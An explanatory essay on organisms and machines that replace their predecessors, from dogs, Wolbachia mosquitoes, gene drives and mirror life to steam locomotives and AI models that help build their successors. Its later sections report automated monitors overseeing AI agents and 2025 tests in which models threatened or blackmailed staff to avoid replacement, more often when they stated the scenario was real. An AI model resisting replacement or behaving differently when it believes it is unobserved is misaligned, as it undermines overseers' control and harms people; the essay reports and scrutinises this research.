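People began to reshape other species long before they knew about genes. They have bred dogs, cattle and crops that far outnumber their wild relatives, and since 2010 they have put laboratory-made genomes into living cells. Some of these organisms replaced wild ones, and their makers did not always keep control of them.

### Dogs, cattle and maize

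Dogs descend from grey wolves that began living alongside people at least 15,000 years ago, several thousand years before farming. The world has an estimated 700 million to 1 billion dogs and 200,000 to 250,000 wolves, or about 3,000 to 5,000 dogs for every wolf. In 2023, Lior Greenspoon of the Weizmann Institute of Science and colleagues estimated that the world's dogs weigh about as much as all wild land mammals combined.

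Dogs mostly live on food that people give them or throw away, and wolves declined mainly because people killed them and cleared their habitat, so dogs did not become so numerous by outcompeting wolves. It is more plausible that cattle outcompeted their wild ancestor, the aurochs, which lost pasture to farmers' herds, though people also hunted it. The last known aurochs died in Poland in 1627, and there are now about 1.5 billion cattle. Cattle were generally smaller than aurochs and would probably have lost most fights with them, but herders protected the cattle.

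Maize descends from teosinte, a wild grass of south-western Mexico that people began to cultivate about 9,000 years ago. A teosinte ear has about 5 to 12 kernels, each in a hard case, while a modern maize ear has several hundred bare ones. Farmers harvest about 200 million hectares of maize a year, or about 10 trillion plants at 50,000 per hectare. Nobody has counted teosinte, but it still grows wild in Mexico, sometimes as a weed in maize fields.

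The people who began domesticating plants and animals could not have been aiming at modern maize or dachshunds. People who keep the best animals or plants alter the breed without meaning to, which Darwin called "unconscious selection". Wild wheat, for example, drops its grain when ripe, so harvesters gather more from the few plants that hold on to theirs. If they sow part of the harvest, those plants become more common. Gordon Hillman and Stuart Davies calculated in 1990 that this could have transformed wheat within 200 years. Archaeological remains show that it took one or two thousand years, so the selection was probably weak and mostly unintended.

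Deliberate selection can be much faster. In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding only the tamest foxes from fur farms, which had already bred them for decades. Within about six generations, some of his foxes whined for attention and licked people's hands. Most modern dog breeds also came from deliberate breeding, largely in the past 200 years.

People control some of these organisms more than others. Maize can't spread without people, because its kernels stay on the cob inside the husk. Dogs can survive without an owner, and most roam freely and choose their own mates. In Australia, dogs that arrived with seafarers at least 3,000 years ago became dingoes, which hunt for themselves. The thylacine, a dog-sized marsupial predator, disappeared from the mainland at about the same time but survived into the twentieth century in Tasmania, which dingoes never reached. Its disappearance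 from the mainland is closer to Moravec's contest between marsupials and placentals than anything in the South American fossil record. But the mainland's human population was also growing around then, and the climate was becoming drier, so the dingo may not have been the main cause.

### Mosquitoes with a borrowed bacterium

Public-health researchers have since set out to replace wild populations. One target is *Aedes aegypti*, the main mosquito that spreads dengue. *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that lives inside the cells of many insects, does not occur naturally in this species. Researchers moved a strain called wMel from fruit flies into the mosquito and found that it greatly reduced the mosquito's ability to transmit dengue.

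*The spread of Wolbachia through mosquito populations* (Jiggins, 2017) explains that the bacterium spreads by giving infected females a reproductive advantage. Only females pass it to their young, but it also alters the sperm of infected males so that the resulting embryos die unless the mother is infected too. An infected female can therefore breed with any male, while an uninfected female loses offspring whenever her mate is infected.

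Infection also has a cost, because infected females have about 20% fewer offspring. Whether the bacterium spreads depends on which loss is greater. Let sf be the fraction of offspring that an infected female loses because of the infection, sh the fraction of embryos that die when an uninfected female mates with an infected male, and p the share of mosquitoes that are infected. An uninfected female has a chance p of meeting an infected male, so on average she loses sh·p of her offspring. The two losses are equal at a threshold frequency of

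p = sf/sh

If sf is 0.2 and sh is 0.9, the threshold is 0.2/0.9, or about 22%. Turelli and Barton (2017), in *Deploying dengue-suppressing Wolbachia*, put sh close to 1 for this strain, which would lower the threshold to 20%. Jiggins gives a range of 20% to 30%. The table shows two releases in an isolated population, using Turelli and Barton's equation for change between generations and a threshold of 22%.

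| Generations after the release | Infected, starting at 15% | Infected, starting at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 30% |
| 5 | 10% | 49% |
| 10 | 5% | 99% |

This is an incumbency effect, as in the competition equations when whichever species came first held its place. Uninfected mosquitoes keep out small numbers of infected ones, so a release has to be large enough to overcome them. The infected mosquitoes also breed less well. They replace uninfected ones because matings between infected males and uninfected females fail, so "superior competitor" is a poor description of them.

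Researchers released infected mosquitoes at three sites in Cairns, Australia. The infection spread outward from the two larger sites by roughly 100 to 200 metres a year and nearly doubled its area in two years, but it did not cross major roads. At the smallest site, the infected area shrank by about half within a year as uninfected mosquitoes flew in from the surrounding streets. The release there failed, as predicted in theory for a site of this size, but only one such site was tested.

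The best evidence that such a replacement protects people comes from the Indonesian city of Yogyakarta. For *Efficacy of Wolbachia-infected mosquito deployments for the control of dengue*, Utarini, Indriani and colleagues (2021) divided an area of 26 square kilometres, with about 312,000 residents, into 24 clusters. In 12 clusters chosen at random, they released mosquitoes infected with the bacterium *Wolbachia*, as eggs, over several months in 2017. *Aedes aegypti abundance and insecticide resistance profiles* reports that releases in a cluster stopped once more than 60% of the mosquitoes caught there had carried the bacterium for three release weeks in a row. The infection kept spreading after the releases ended, and over the next 27 months typically 96% of the mosquitoes caught carried it.

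Local clinics then enrolled patients aged 3 to 45 who had a fever, and tested them for dengue. Patients whose fever had another cause served as the comparison group, so differences between clusters in how readily people visited a clinic were less likely to skew the result. In the treated clusters, 67 of 2,905 patients had dengue (2.3%), compared with 318 of 3,401 in the untreated clusters (9.4%). Utarini and colleagues calculated a protective efficacy of 77.1% (95% confidence interval 65.3% to 84.9%). The difference in hospital admissions for dengue was proportionally larger, with 13 patients (0.4%) admitted in the treated clusters and 102 (3%) in the untreated clusters.

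The trial had no placebo, but most people in the treated clusters probably did not know that mosquitoes had been released near them, and similar numbers of patients came from each group. The COVID-19 pandemic ended the trial slightly early, with 385 dengue cases instead of the planned 400.

By the second year, mosquitoes carrying the bacterium had reached the edges of some untreated clusters, so the people who release them have only partial control over where their descendants spread. They could in theory reverse the change by releasing enough uninfected mosquitoes to bring the infection back below the threshold, but that would put large numbers of insects that transmit dengue into a city. The mosquitoes that were replaced were uninfected members of the same species, *Aedes aegypti*, which still lives in Yogyakarta.

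### Gene drives

A gene normally passes to about half of an animal's offspring. A gene drive is a genetic element that passes to nearly all of them, so it can spread even if it harms its carriers. If a drive does not harm its carriers and one mosquito in 1,000 has it at first, the share of carriers roughly doubles in each early generation and reaches 64% after ten. Unlike *Wolbachia*, a drive of this kind can spread from a small release, so it is harder to confine.

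Researchers are developing two kinds of gene drive against malaria. A suppression drive shrinks a mosquito population, for example by leaving females sterile. A modification drive would replace the population with mosquitoes that don't transmit the parasite. In 2018, Kyrou, Hammond and colleagues reported in *A CRISPR–Cas9 gene drive targeting doublesex causes complete population suppression* that a suppression drive had wiped out small caged populations of *Anopheles gambiae*, a major carrier of malaria in Africa. This took 7 to 11 generations, according to *Assessing CRISPR/Cas9 potential in SDG3 attainment*.

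In *Gene-drive suppression of mosquito populations in large cages*, Hammond, Pollegioni and colleagues (2021) repeated the test in cages of 4.7 cubic metres, where mosquitoes of all ages lived together and could swarm before mating. They added the drive to four cages and left two without it. All four treated populations died out within 245 to 311 days, while the other two kept laying eggs. The team found no mutation that would have let the mosquitoes resist the drive and still reproduce. But the cages had no seasons, predators or mosquitoes arriving from elsewhere, and a wild population offers far more chances for a resistant mutation to arise.

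No one has released gene-drive mosquitoes into the wild (UA.News, *African countries seek to decide the fate of gene drive themselves*). Target Malaria, the research consortium behind the cage experiments, hopes to hold field trials in Africa in 2030 (*Common questions about gene drive*, 2026). Transmission Zero, which works on modification drives, is also aiming for 2030 (Nation, *Gene drive mosquitoes set for 2029 release to fight malaria*). Its researchers have altered local mosquitoes in a contained laboratory so that the malaria parasite develops poorly in them (Imperial College London, *Imperial-led project brings gene-drive mosquitoes closer to reality in Africa*).

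Governments can still stop this work before a gene drive is released. On 11 August 2025, Target Malaria released genetically modified mosquitoes without a gene drive in Burkina Faso. A week later the authorities suspended the project, and on 22 August the government announced its end. UA.News lists biosafety, limited impact and scientific sovereignty as the reasons.

A national veto would be less effective after gene drive mosquitoes were released. In *Create legal path for gene drive mosquitoes, experts say* (The Star, 2025), Charles Mugoya, who works on regulation for Target Malaria, says the mosquitoes "will not be confined to one region because they move". *As malaria spreads, Africa needs data on gene-edited mosquitos* (Think Global Health) raises the question of what would happen if they entered a country that had never agreed to them.

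A suppression drive might also lead to an opportunistic replacement by species its makers did not choose. Federica Bernardini, one of the Imperial College London researchers, expects that other insects might take over the missing mosquitoes' ecological roles without transmitting malaria, according to News Ghana's *Gene-Modified Males Could Collapse Malaria Mosquito Populations*.

### Genomes made in the laboratory

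In 2010, a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute in the United States assembled an entire bacterial genome from chemically made DNA and put it into a cell of a related species. The new genome took control of the cell, and the cell's descendants had only the proteins that the new genome specified. The popular description "synthetic life" exaggerates how much was new, since the team copied nearly all of the DNA sequence from a natural bacterium and used an existing cell for everything except the genome.

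Later projects changed more of the genome. In 2016, the JCVI team removed every gene it could while keeping the bacterium alive and growing reasonably fast, which left 473. In Cambridge, Jason Chin's team rewrote the genome of *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium. DNA encodes proteins in three-letter words, and some of the 64 possible words have the same meaning as others. The team replaced some words with their synonyms throughout the genome, so that the bacterium used only 61 words, and in a later version only 57.

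| Genome | What the makers designed | What they copied | Time between divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| JCVI-syn1.0 (2010) | Coded "watermarks" and a few small changes | Nearly all of a genome of 1.08 million letters | About 1 hour |
| JCVI-syn3.0 (2016) | Which genes to leave out, and a new order for some of the rest | 473 natural genes | About 3 hours |
| Syn61 (2019) | More than 18,000 changes of spelling | Almost all the proteins of *E. coli* | About 1.6 times its natural parent's |
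| Syn57 (2025) | More than 100,000 changes of spelling | Almost all the proteins of *E. coli* | About 4 times its natural parent's |

The people who made these bacteria did so deliberately and designed some of their traits. But the more they changed, the more slowly the bacteria grew, so these cells are unlikely to displace anything in the wild. The JCVI team also did not know what 149 of its cell's 473 genes did, only that the cell needed them.

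Engineered organisms can still evolve. Jay Lennon of Indiana University and colleagues reported in 2023 that a version of the minimal cell had lost about half its fitness compared with the 2010 bacterium, but regained it within 2,000 generations through unplanned mutations.

A cell built without starting from a living one would rely less on copying existing life. In 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota reported that they had assembled a cell-like system, nicknamed SpudCell, from non-living chemicals. It copied its genome, grew and divided for a few generations. *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a Straits Times article by researchers at the National University of Singapore, points out that SpudCell is still not alive in the usual sense.

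### The organism that its possible makers decided against

Many of life's molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but living things almost always use the same one. Their proteins consist of "left-handed" building blocks, and their DNA contains a "right-handed" sugar. Chemists have made mirror-image molecules for decades, and some are useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Some biologists hoped to eventually build a whole mirror bacterium.

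In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should make mirror life (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, 2024). The group included two Nobel laureates and several people who had worked towards making it. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been trying to make a mirror cell but changed course in 2023, according to Common Dreams.

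They reason that, because organisms recognise one another's molecules by shape, immune systems might fail to detect a mirror bacterium, and the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might leave it alone. It could then cause lethal infections in people, other animals and plants. Because it could use fewer nutrients, it would be at a disadvantage in finding food, but it could still spread if nothing killed it. It would do most of its harm by infection rather than by taking other organisms' resources.

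Much of this is extrapolation, because the only way to confirm that a mirror bacterium would spread is to make one, which the scientists want to prevent. They judged that the ability to build one was at least a decade away. Two of them, writing in Think Global Health, gave a range of 10 to 30 years. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has since argued that a sufficiently powerful AI model could shorten that time considerably.

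In March 2026, a scientific board that advises the UN Secretary-General called the risks of mirror life "extraordinarily high", and UNESCO's bioethics committee has asked for a global moratorium. In July, the United States barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms. However, there is no binding international ban, and many of the restrictions do not cover private money. At the end of July, Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* that governments had not yet set out policies.

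In a related strategy, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, the research organisation RAND warns that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. Prevention would therefore have to come first. Scientists disagree about how early in the research to set limits, because the same techniques produce useful mirror-image drugs.

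People who could have helped to make a dangerous organism, the mirror bacterium, gave up the attempt and asked others to do the same. Restraint was relatively easy because a living mirror bacterium offers hardly any practical benefit, few laboratories had made it a goal, and the danger was apparent years before anyone could build one. Even so, a single laboratory that ignored the warning could eventually build one, and RAND expects that some scientists might ignore it.

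### Edited children and Altman's "first"

The most literal way to design descendants is to change the DNA of a human embryo, called germline editing, because the child can then pass the change on. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells, to make the girls resistant to infection. A third edited child was born the following year.

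The design was crude. Some people of European descent have a natural mutation that disables this gene, but neither twin received it. Each had new, untested changes instead, and one girl still had a normal copy of the gene, so she would probably have little or no protection. He used CRISPR-Cas9, which cuts both strands of the DNA. Later studies found that this can cause large unintended changes in embryos, possibly including the loss of a whole chromosome. He received a three-year prison sentence in 2019.

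In *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*, Hunt (2026) counts 70 countries whose laws rule out germline editing. She also describes two 2026 studies in which researchers edited early human embryos with base editing, a newer technique that changes a single DNA letter without cutting both strands. In the United States, Congress has long barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering experiments that would lead to edited babies.

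Several American companies hope this will change. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes the New York laboratory of Origin Genomics, which tests gene editors on cells from donated embryos. Its head, Cathy Tie, wants to prevent inherited diseases and says she has no interest in enhancement. Her previous company, Manhattan Genomics, shut down in March 2026. Preventive, in San Francisco, also works on embryo editing, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that Altman was a backer. None of these companies has announced a birth.

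Critics doubt that the industry will stop at preventing disease. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that the companies are "really in the business of embryo — and thus ultimately baby — improvement". Some people in the field say openly that they want to do more than prevent disease. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* covers a June 2025 meeting in Berkeley where participants discussed making people smarter and stronger. One speaker, the physicist Stephen Hsu, predicted that historians studying the time "when humans seized control of their own evolution" would single out the meeting.

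Altman's claim that humans will be the first species to design its own descendants holds up fairly well against this evidence. No other species is known to have done it, and breeding dogs or maize does not count, because they are not descended from their breeders. Altman wrote in 2017 as if this were still to come, but the gene-edited twins were born the next year. On a looser reading, it had already happened when he wrote. In 2001, a fertility team in New Jersey reported that healthy children had inherited mitochondrial DNA from an egg donor as well as from their mother, and called this the first human germline modification. But the team had moved natural DNA from one egg to another without designing any of it.

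The claim therefore depends more on how much "design" it requires than on the word "first". He Jiankui chose one trait, altered one of about 20,000 genes, and did not get the change he wanted. Companies that screen embryos for height or IQ choose among chance combinations of the parents' genes, which is closer to selective breeding. Nobody has yet designed a human descendant the way an engineer designs a bridge.

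The edited children meet the first of the four conditions for an engineered successor and partly meet the second. They are not known to be more capable than their parents, and they have not replaced anyone. Even widespread editing would replace the original version of a gene slowly. If 1% of all babies, more than a million a year, had both copies of one gene edited, and the edit did not affect how many children they had, the original version would take about 69 generations, or 2,000 years, to become half as common. By then, nearly everyone with the edited gene would also have unedited ancestors.

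## Machines that replaced machines, and AI systems that help build the next ones

Machines replace one another much faster than genes do, and people usually record why. Steam locomotives pulled most of the world's trains for about a century. By the mid-1960s, every major manufacturer in Europe and North America had stopped building them because diesel and electric locomotives did the same work at lower cost. Sometimes people lose their work to a machine they built, and AI companies now use their current AI systems to help build the ones that will replace those systems.

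### Steam locomotives and their rivals

Strotz and Lieberman, two palaeontologists, chose steam locomotives as their guide to competitive exclusion because nobody doubts why they disappeared.

They first ruled out other causes. Engineers still know how to build steam locomotives. Coal never ran short, and its inflation-adjusted price did not change while steam had rivals. Railways were carrying more freight. But steam had gained three rivals for the same passengers and freight: electric traction from 1881, mass-produced cars from 1901 and commercial diesel locomotives from 1925.

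The data cover about 16,000 locomotive designs, from Stephenson's *Rocket* in 1829 to the last new designs in 1964. For each design, Strotz and Lieberman used the tractive effort, which is the greatest force the locomotive can pull with. Pulling force covers most of what a locomotive is for. They calculated the average, highest, lowest and most common values for each year, then used a statistical method to find the years when the trends changed.

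The average followed a random walk, with no consistent direction in its yearly changes, until 1881, when an electric tramway opened in the suburbs of Berlin. After that it climbed. Strotz and Lieberman suggest that electric traction was taking over short suburban routes, where a weak engine was enough, while railways increasingly needed powerful engines for freight and fast long-distance trains. They describe three stages on the path to extinction, which the table lists with the corresponding dates from their data.

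| Stage | What happens to the designs | Steam locomotives |
|---|---|---|
| Safe zone | There is no direct rival, and the average drifts | 1829 to 1881 |
| Danger zone | The average moves in one direction and the strongest designs near a physical limit, but the weakest designs survive | 1881 to about 1921 |
| Extinction zone | The weakest designs go too, so rivals now threaten every use | From about 1921 |

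Steam locomotives reached their physical limit around the First World War. The most powerful pulled harder than their couplings could withstand, and the largest had trouble fitting through tunnels. Some of the largest were usable only after their owners had split each into two locomotives. The weakest designs began to disappear around 1921, as better roads let cars and lorries take over light traffic.

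Factories built more steam locomotives during the Second World War because oil was scarce and governments restricted the production of diesels. After the war, steam production fell back to its earlier level and then almost stopped. American railways had nearly 40,000 steam locomotives in 1945 and only a few hundred by 1960. China, where coal and labour were cheap, kept building them for main lines until 1988.

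The evidence for the early stages is weaker than it looks. Strotz and Lieberman report that, before 1881, the random walk had all the statistical support and the directional model had none. But a random walk is the directional model with an average step of zero, so the directional model can fit at least as well. After the usual penalty for one extra parameter, it should keep at least about a quarter of the support. The Berlin tramway was also only about 2.5 kilometres long, and could hardly have changed locomotive design in America within a year. Steel rails, better brakes and heavier freight traffic were encouraging railways to buy stronger engines at around the same time. These doubts don't affect the last stage, when railways scrapped steam engines and bought diesels.

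Strotz and Lieberman add that rivals in nature seldom overlap as completely as steam and diesel locomotives did. A train needs only so much pulling power, so a diesel that pulls it leaves nothing for a steam engine to do. This is close to the case in the competition equations where both coefficients are 1 and the better competitor always wins. Steam locomotives also couldn't switch to another kind of work. Strotz and Lieberman found a similar pattern in the body sizes of the Borophaginae, the extinct North American dogs, but they say nobody has yet gathered the data to show how common it is among fossils.

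### The firms that built both kinds

The leading American makers of steam locomotives saw diesels coming and tried to build them. The American Locomotive Company (ALCO) helped build the first commercial diesel in 1925, with General Electric supplying the electrical equipment and Ingersoll-Rand the engine. Baldwin, in Philadelphia, built an experimental diesel the same year. But Baldwin's managers still believed in steam, and in 1930 the company's chairman, Samuel Vauclain, predicted that steam would dominate until at least 1980.

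Baldwin stopped making locomotives in 1956. ALCO lasted until 1969, by which time its former partner, General Electric, was selling competing diesels. Most of the American market went to Electro-Motive, a division of General Motors that had never made a steam locomotive.

During the Second World War, the US government let Electro-Motive build diesels for long-distance freight while mostly limiting ALCO and Baldwin to steam locomotives and small diesels for shunting. The two firms later blamed this for their failure. The historian Albert Churella gives more weight to how they were run. They were used to designing locomotives to order for each railway, while Electro-Motive sold a few standard models built from interchangeable parts. Their established position helped them little, because much of what they knew applied only to steam.

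A steam locomotive needs a fireman to tend the fire and a diesel doesn't, but in 1937 the American firemen's union won an agreement that kept firemen on many diesels. Railways could not remove most of them from freight trains until a government arbitration board allowed it in 1963. The union protected its members' jobs for a generation but did not slow the switch to diesels.

Engineers deliberately designed the diesel, and it was more capable than the steam locomotive, measured by cost per ton moved. But people made the diesel, not steam locomotives, and it did not replace people, so it is not an engineered successor to either. ALCO comes closer because it helped create the machine that ended its main business, but rival firms took its position.

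### People who programmed their own replacement

Until the middle of the twentieth century, a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living. During the Second World War, the US Army employed a large group of them, mostly women, at the University of Pennsylvania to work out tables that gunners used to aim. Calculating one shell's path took a skilled person with a desk calculator about 20 hours.

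In 1945, the army chose six of these women, including Kathleen McNulty, Betty Snyder and Jean Jennings, to program ENIAC, an electronic computer that John Mauchly and Presper Eckert had designed at the same university. They had no manuals or programming languages, so they studied the wiring diagrams and worked out how to set the switches and cables for each calculation.

ENIAC could calculate a shell's path in about 30 seconds, 2,400 times as fast as a person. A firing table with 3,000 paths would have taken one person 60,000 hours, or 30 working years, and ENIAC 25 hours, though setting up the machine for a new kind of problem could take days.

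The occupation largely disappeared over the next 25 years. Some human computers became programmers. Snyder, later known as Betty Holberton, helped develop the programming language COBOL. At a government aeronautics laboratory in Virginia, Dorothy Vaughan taught herself and her colleagues to program when electronic computers arrived. Others left or moved to different work. Most of those whose occupation disappeared had no part in creating the machines.

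This case nearly meets all four conditions for an engineered successor, but only at a single task. The six women intended their programs to work, and they designed the instructions but not the machine. ENIAC was far faster than human computers, and machines like it took over their job. But people stayed in control, because they still chose what to calculate, checked the answers and could turn the machine off.

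### How much AI research AI systems now do

The companies that build AI models now use them to help make the next ones. The work includes engineering, such as writing code and running training, and research, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and not their value. The 80% figure may be slightly too low, since the company can't trace all the code Claude wrote.

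Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. In one regular test, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025, the best Claude model made the code about 3 times as fast, and by April 2026 a newer one made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic cautions that these multiples depend on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that they don't translate into real training speeds.

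Choosing what to do next is harder. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a poor choice, and asked Claude models what they would have done. Another Claude model, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Anthropic still relies on people to decide which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an idea.

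In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a broader measure, an index that rates each kind of research task from 0, where AI has no part, to 5, where AI works without people. At level 4, AI does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that 26% of the work had reached level 4 by August, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% had reached at least level 3, where AI does large pieces under close direction, and none had reached level 5.

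Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks in its own work records, sorted into 542 categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model gave the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company accepts the risk in having AI judge AI's work, and that no standard method exists. The index also doesn't measure how important the tasks are, so the 74% of work that Claude doesn't lead could include most of the decisions that determine whether a model succeeds.

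OpenAI made a similar announcement on 6 September 2026. It said that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. OpenAI hopes to have an AI system that can do the work of a researcher by March 2028, a goal mentioned in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

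### What outsiders have found

*When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the public evidence depends almost entirely on the patchy information these companies choose to release. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) adds that most other data come from standard tests, which may not reflect how much real research AI does.

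The fullest outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as measured by Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many tests.

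METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but called that figure very uncertain. If the 80% is a share of the extra speed, then without AI's help Anthropic's models would still be improving about 1.2 times as fast as before.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the scores are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. The index covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on ordinary work. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the years used for comparison (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). However, Anthropic's own recent estimate of 1.7 did not include the newest unreleased models.

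Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the removal in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

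Still, METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

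Some researchers had expected much less. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk at Redwood Research, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

### Why twelve times the output is not twelve times the progress

Anthropic's employees report far larger gains than METR measured.

| What the estimate covers | Increase | Main weakness |
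|---|---|---|
| Code added per engineer, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times | Counts lines, whatever their value |
| Employees' own output, March 2026 | 4 times | 130 people judging themselves |
| Employees' own output, October 2026 | 12 times | Informal polls, answered quickly |
| Improvement of Anthropic's models, October 2026 | 1.9 times | Covers tasks that are easy to check |

Self-reports are poor evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a staff survey, partly because few people answered it and partly because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. But the polls and the measured pace could differ this much even if every employee judged that correctly.

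The reason is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that Anthropic applies to its own work. If only part of a process gets faster, the rest limits the overall speedup. For example, if AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the other 45% unchanged, the whole process takes 0.45 + 0.55/12 of the original time, so it goes only about twice as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the process would go only 2.2 times as fast. For a much larger speedup, AI would have to take over some of the remaining 45%.

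Anthropic has already reached this limit. Its engineers now produce code faster than colleagues can review it, and its staff have more ideas than they can pursue. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that the company's AI agents, which carry out a series of steps by themselves, spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond.

### Could the process keep itself going?

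If a model helps to build a better model, which then helps even more, progress might in principle keep accelerating. Whether it does depends on how much each improvement speeds up research and how much harder the next improvement is to find.

Suppose a model's ability takes 12 months to double the first time, and each further doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before. The table shows how many months each doubling would take, depending on how much the previous one sped up research.

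| Speed-up from each doubling | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 12 | 15 | 18.8 | 23.4 |
| 1.5 times | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 times | 12 | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 |

With a speed-up of 1.2, AI helps at every stage but progress still slows down. With a speed-up of 2, the waits shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. That can't happen, because chips, electricity or the time experiments take would eventually limit progress.

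These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones with much precision. METR's result does not settle the matter either, because a single large gain from better tools could double the pace of progress without raising it further. METR found no sign of an obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress within a year, but Infobae reports that METR was not confident in this finding, having changed its mind several times during the study.

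### Who is replacing whom?

If an older Claude model counts as the maker, its successor is more capable and takes over its customers. But people at Anthropic decide to build the new model and set the goals of the research that shapes it, so the intention comes from them. The older model contributes code and experiments, which only partly meets the design condition. An AI system that met all four conditions would choose to build its successor and design it without help. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and no company claims to have achieved it.

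If Anthropic's employees are the makers, the intention is clear. They also design the model, though less fully than engineers design a locomotive, because training gives it many traits that nobody specified. It is better than they are at some tasks, and it now types most of the code they used to type themselves.

AI may also be replacing some people Anthropic would otherwise have hired. Business Today reports that junior technical hiring at the company fell from 27% to 9%. Since March 2026, Anthropic's AI agents have together worked more hours than its employees, though hours are a weak measure because the agents spend so many of them waiting. Employees are also spending more of their time directing AI, with setting up and supervising AI systems rising from 10% of their interactive sessions with AI in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

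So far this resembles what happened to the human computers. But ENIAC could not learn to choose which calculations were worth doing, and Claude models are improving at a similar kind of choice. In cases where researchers had taken a wrong turn, the best model in November 2025 made a better choice 51% of the time. Five months later, the figure was 64%.

Anthropic's employees also see little of what the agents do. About 30,000 agents run on the company's main internal platform at any time. Automated monitors check every action, and in August they blocked more than 20,000 decisions, about one in 47,000. Raj reports that the monitors flag around 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reach a person. Anthropic's staff have kept control, since they can still stop the agents and decide what to train, but they increasingly depend on other AI systems to detect when they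 should use it.

### Models told that they would be replaced

AI companies regularly retire old models, and in 2025 several teams tested how models would respond to invented situations in which people planned to shut them down or replace them. In June 2025, Anthropic reported tests of 16 models from several developers, each acting as an assistant at a fictional firm. Models from every developer sometimes acted against the firm, for example by threatening the person responsible for replacing them.

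The situations were highly artificial. The researchers had left the model almost no way to avoid replacement or reach its goal except a harmful act, and had placed the means to do it in plain view. Real workplaces offer other options, such as objecting. The models may also have recognised the plot, since their training text includes many stories about machines that refuse to be switched off. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such behaviour in real use.

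The tests also don't show that the models wanted to survive. Some acted harmfully when their instructions conflicted with the firm's plans, even though nobody was going to replace them. A model that pursues an assigned goal too single-mindedly might resist replacement only because a replaced model can't finish the task. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 7% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. Blackmail could therefore be more common outside the laboratory, but what a model writes about its situation is not a reliable guide to what caused its behaviour.

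In ordinary use, a model has no chance to resist or accept its replacement, because the company stops running it. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep copies of the models it had released and to interview each one before retirement, partly because of the test results. The most effective resistance to a replacement so far has come from people. When OpenAI replaced its model GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained that the company brought the old model back for paying customers within days.

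## What people in AI infer from these precedents

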